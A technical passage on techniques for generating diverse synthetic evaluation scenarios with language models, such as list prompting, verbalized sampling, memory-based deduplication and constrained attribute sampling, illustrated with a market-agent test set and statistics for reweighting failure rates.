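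El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025), in *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation*, compared asking for one text per call with asking for 20. They had GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, write software requirements as training data for four classification tasks. With 20 per call, the average cosine similarity between texts fell by 22 to 28%. Classifiers trained on these texts also scored 6 to 44 F1 points higher on real requirements. However, the published settings imply 72 combinations of attributes and about seven texts per combination for each label, so many lists may have held fewer than 20 texts.

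The same team also had a model revise the prompt repeatedly to increase the embedding distance within a batch. Similarity across the finished sets hardly changed. The classifiers improved on two tasks and got worse on the other two.

### Does adding probabilities help?

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced verbalized sampling, ask the model for five responses and a probability for each. They instruct it to sample either from the full distribution or only from responses with a probability below 0.10. They argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical answer to any request. A request for one joke therefore tends to produce the same joke, while a request for a distribution of jokes should produce one that resembles the spread of jokes in the pretraining text.

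Verbalized sampling produced poems, stories and jokes with 1.6 to 2.1 times the embedding diversity of those produced by asking for one response per call. With the post-trained Tulu 3 model, it kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity on poems, while asking for single responses kept 23.8%. The larger models in the study gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from verbalized sampling as the smaller ones.

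Those comparisons combine the effect of the list with the effect of the probabilities. The team's human study separates them. People rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One per call | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list accounts for nearly all the gain in diversity for jokes. For stories, which are closer to scenarios, a plain list made almost no difference, but adding probabilities increased diversity.

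Liu and colleagues, who built the router for choosing among generators, found less benefit. They asked models to list every answer they could think of, with and without probabilities, and repeated the request until they had 200 answers per question. The table gives the diversity coverage of those 200 answers, in percent. The detailed wording is based on Zhang and colleagues' prompt.

| Wording of the request | Llama 8B, plain | Llama 8B, with probabilities | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, with probabilities |
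|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, in the user's message | 26.1 | 23.8 | 24.8 | 19.6 |
| Detailed, in the system prompt | 24.6 | 25.5 | 16.9 | 17.5 |

Each model got its best result with the short plain list. Adding probabilities helped slightly with the detailed wording and hurt with the short wording. For GPT-4o, the wording had a larger effect than the probabilities.

Both studies can be right because they measured different things. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between answers in lists of five, while Liu and colleagues counted distinct answers, weighted by quality, in lists as long as the model would write. The count is closer to what an auditor of a scenario set needs. Good evidence supports requesting a list, but a developer should test the probabilities on the actual brief before relying on them.

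Asking for lists lowers the quality of the answers. Liu and colleagues chose a model at random for each request. Among 50 answers, asking for full lists instead of one answer per call raised the number of distinct answers from 13.7 to 27.8, but lowered average quality from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10. Quality also declined towards the end of a list. On another set of questions, answers in lists were about two-thirds shorter. A market scenario cut by two-thirds might well lose the rule that decides what the agent should do. A developer can instead ask for a list of one-sentence premises and have the model expand each one in a separate call.

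### Stated probabilities and real frequencies

The probabilities a model writes in a verbalized list don't control how often each scenario appears in the set. If the list gives a shortage a probability of 0.6 and a breakdown 0.05, the set still gets one of each, unless a program uses the probabilities to choose between them.

The probabilities a model states can also be impossible. Lingo and Chhajer had GPT-5-mini estimate, for each of 1,000 packaging ideas, the probability that it would appear in response to the prompt. The model gave 852 ideas a probability of 0.10 or more, and 826 of those were not near-duplicates of any earlier idea. At most ten different ideas can each have a probability that high, or 50 if the probability refers to a batch of five ideas. The estimates were also nearly useless for ranking, since ideas with higher stated probabilities were barely closer to the centre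 of the set (a rank correlation of −0.065 with distance).

The estimates can be better for short, familiar answers. When Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet list the US states with probabilities, the average over ten trials was close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text. But those frequencies measure how often people write about each state. Even a perfect estimate of how often people write about shortages would not measure how often shortages occur in a particular market.

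### Carrying memory between calls

Lingo and Chhajer's method, Dynamic Context Evolution, deals with repetition across calls. It generates ideas in batches of five and has three components:

1. A probability filter. The prompt asks for ideas with a stated probability below 0.10, and a program discards any at or above that.
2. A memory. The program embeds every accepted idea and rejects a new one if its cosine similarity to any of them exceeds 0.85.
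3. A rebuilt prompt. Before each batch, the program inserts the ten latest ideas, five ideas from crowded regions of the embedding space, and a count of ideas by category. It also adds one of four instructions in rotation, such as to fill the emptiest categories or to obey an extreme constraint.

The ablation on packaging ideas used 200 batches for each combination of components. The table shows the share of repeats, averaged where a combination had several runs. It also shows the number of clusters in every run for the combinations with no components and with all three, and the single count that Lingo and Chhajer published for each of the others.

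| Components | Repeats in late batches | Clusters of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 2, 14, 17 |
| Filter | 3.2% | 14 |
| Memory | 0% | 9 |
| Filter and memory | 0% | 2 |
| Rebuilt prompt | 2.8% | 17 |
| Rebuilt prompt and memory | 0% | 19 |
| All three | 0% | 17, 18, 18 |

The memory's threshold guarantees the zeros, so the cluster counts are more informative. The five published counts with a rebuilt prompt range from 17 to 19, and the six without one range from 2 to 17. However, these counts include only clusters of at least five ideas. With a minimum of three, the runs without any components averaged 33 clusters and the full method averaged 20.

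Rejection rates are better evidence that rebuilding the prompt helps. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the memory rejected 30.1% of ideas when the prompt stayed fixed and 11.0% when the program rebuilt it. For exam questions written by GPT-5-mini, the rate fell from 15.5% to 8.1%. Both models repeated themselves less, at least as measured by the embedding.

The probability filter seems to have contributed little. In the full packaging run, the program discarded 50 of 1,000 ideas, and the published near-duplicate rate (5.0%) accounts for all 50. The model apparently wrote probabilities below 0.10, as the prompt asked. The ideas may also have been more unusual, but we can't tell that from the probabilities the model wrote.

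The method costs about $0.50 to $0.60 per 1,000 one-paragraph candidate ideas with GPT-5-mini, and full scenarios would cost more. A developer who adopts it should replace the model's category labels with a fixed taxonomy. The model invented 707 labels for 950 ideas, which made nearly every category look empty. With a fixed taxonomy, the program could use the counts to find which kinds of scenario the set still lacks.

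### Constrained sampling, step by step

With a taxonomy, the developer doesn't need to leave the choice of situation to the model at all. In constrained sampling, a program chooses the attributes and the model only writes the text:

1. The program draws a value for each attribute, for example "broker, commission against the client, breakdown of the recording system, private messages".
2. It checks the combination against the list of impossible ones and draws again if necessary.
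3. The model writes a scenario with those attributes.
4. A second model reads the scenario without seeing the requested values and fills in the attribute form. The program compares the two, and a separate check covers validity.
5. If they don't match, the model writes a new scenario for the same attributes. After, say, five failures, the program records the cell for a person to examine.

Rejecting impossible combinations can change the mix of scenarios. In the market taxonomy, each of the five disturbances appears in 36 of the 180 combinations, but 24 of the price-fixing combinations are impossible. If the program redraws all four attributes after every rejection, price-fixing falls from 20% of scenarios to about 8% (12 of 156). If it draws the disturbance first and redraws only the other attributes, price-fixing stays at 20%.

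Keeping the attributes fixed in the last step matters for a similar reason. Suppose breakdowns should make up 20% of the set, but half of the breakdown scenarios fail the check, compared with a tenth of the others. If each failed scenario were replaced by one with newly drawn attributes, breakdowns would make up only 12% of the set. The combinations of attributes that the generator most often gets wrong would be underrepresented.

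El-Hajjami and Salinesi's tool does the first part of this. It lists all valid combinations of the chosen attributes and divides the texts evenly among them.

### Choosing how to draw

The program can draw attributes in several ways:

| Draw | Rule | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Every possible combination has the same chance | A first look at a large taxonomy |
| Quota | Each value or cell gets a fixed number | Comparing failure rates between kinds |
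| Pairwise | The program takes its combinations from a covering array | Finding failures that depend on two attributes, with few scenarios |
| Risk-weighted | The chance is proportional to frequency times harm | Concentrating on costly failures |

If we draw one of the five disturbances uniformly at random for each of 100 scenarios, each disturbance will appear 20 times on average, with a standard deviation of four. A quota of 20 scenarios per disturbance removes this variation without any drawback.

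A risk-weighted draw picks each disturbance in proportion to its frequency multiplied by its harm. Suppose the disturbances, in the order of the original market table, make up 40, 30, 20, 8 and 2% of real cases. The developer judges a failure over price-fixing to be five times as harmful as one over a shortage, a fraud or an unpaid bill, and a failure over a breakdown to be ten times as harmful. The weights are then 40, 30, 20, 40 and 20, so about 27 out of 100 scenarios would be about price-fixing and 13 about breakdowns, instead of 8 and 2. The harm ratings are judgements, so the developer should publish them with the results.

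### Verbalized rejection sampling

Models often describe a distribution much better than they sample from it, so telling a model the desired proportions and letting it choose each scenario's attributes may not produce those proportions. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, found this gap even for coin flips and reduced it with verbalized rejection sampling.

Ordinary rejection sampling proposes values from an easy distribution Q and accepts some of them, so that the accepted values follow a target distribution P. The probability of accepting x is

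A(x) = P(x) / (M × Q(x)), where M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x)

Suppose the target is 70% shortages and 30% frauds, and the program proposes each half the time. M is 1.4, so the procedure accepts every proposed shortage and 43% of the proposed frauds, and the accepted scenarios match the 70/30 target. In the verbalized version, the program still proposes the value, but the model decides whether to accept it after reading a prompt that describes P, Q and the proposed value.

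Xiao and colleagues tested 101 target probabilities from 0 to 1. With Llama 3.1 70B, the average error fell from 20 percentage points for direct sampling to 6. The error fell even though the model must still choose randomly to accept 43% of frauds, because the program supplies part of the randomness and the model handles the certain acceptances well. If the model's acceptance rate for frauds is off by 10 points, the final shares in this example are off by at most 7.5.

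This method has little use for a list of market attributes, because a program's random draw is more accurate and takes almost no computation. It might be useful when the target is described only in words, such as "typical of a small fishing port", and nobody can turn the description into numbers. That use is untested, because the experiments covered only coin flips and counts of repeated flips.

### Twenty scenarios of each kind

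With a quota of 20 for each disturbance, the market set's effective number by kind rises from 2.56 to 5, the maximum for five kinds. If the check on attributes works, this figure is guaranteed. It therefore reveals nothing about the generator, and the auditor has to look for repetition within each kind. In this invented example, reviewers sort the scenarios by what the agent actually has to deal with:

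| Disturbance | Scenarios | Distinct situations |
|---|---|---|
| A good runs short | 20 | 12 |
| A seller misdescribes the goods | 20 | 9 |
| A buyer does not pay | 20 | 6 |
| Sellers secretly agree on a price | 20 | 4 |
| The system that records trades breaks down | 20 | 3 |

The set has 34 distinct situations. If the situations within each kind are about equally common, the effective number is about 30. The kinds with the fewest situations are also the ones the generator rarely chose by itself. If the agent passes all 20 breakdown tests, the 95% interval for its failure rate on breakdowns has an upper end of 17% when the tests are independent, but 71% when they amount to only three independent tests.

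For breakdowns, the developer could add attributes such as which records disappear, when the system fails, and whether the agent receives a warning. The developer could also request five breakdown scenarios per call and include the earlier ones in the prompt. The program already controls the mix of kinds, so the list helps most with varying the scenarios within a kind.

### Limits of a fixed attribute list

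Constrained sampling can make a repetitive set look varied. For example, the generator might write every scenario as a discovery one hour before closing, followed by a private message offering an easy way out. Changing the role, goods and disturbance in that template changes the embeddings, so the scenarios look well spread. An auditor can detect this by replacing the drawn values with placeholders such as "role" and "disturbance", then searching for near-duplicates across cells. El-Hajjami and Salinesi turned to multi-sample prompting partly because data from their earlier tool, which already controlled attributes, was still less diverse than real data.

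The attribute list also limits what can appear. If the list omits trading halts, the program will never request one, and if the generator writes one anyway, the attribute check will probably reject it. A developer can reserve perhaps ten of every 100 scenarios for an open request that shows the model the known disturbances and asks for a different kind. A person can then decide whether to add the new kinds to the taxonomy.

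Finally, a quota changes the failure rate. If the agent's true rates are those in the original market table (0, 20, 40, 50 and 100%), it will fail about 42 of the 100 scenarios. To estimate the rate in deployment, each scenario needs a weight:

weight = (the kind's share of real cases) / (the kind's share of the set)

The same formula works for risk-weighted draws. With the real shares used for the draw, a shortage counts 0.40/0.20 = 2 times and a breakdown counts 0.02/0.20 = 0.1 times. The weighted failure rate is then 20%, as in the original example.

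In this example, the quota gives the developer 20 breakdown scenarios instead of two but reduces precision only slightly. The standard error of the weighted rate is 3.6 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for a set of 100 that follows the real shares exactly.

Weights can't make up for a kind of case that has no scenarios in the set. If trading halts account for 5% of real cases and the set contains none, the 20% failure rate applies only to the other 95%. The overall failure rate could then be anywhere from 19% to 24%, even if every other number were exact.
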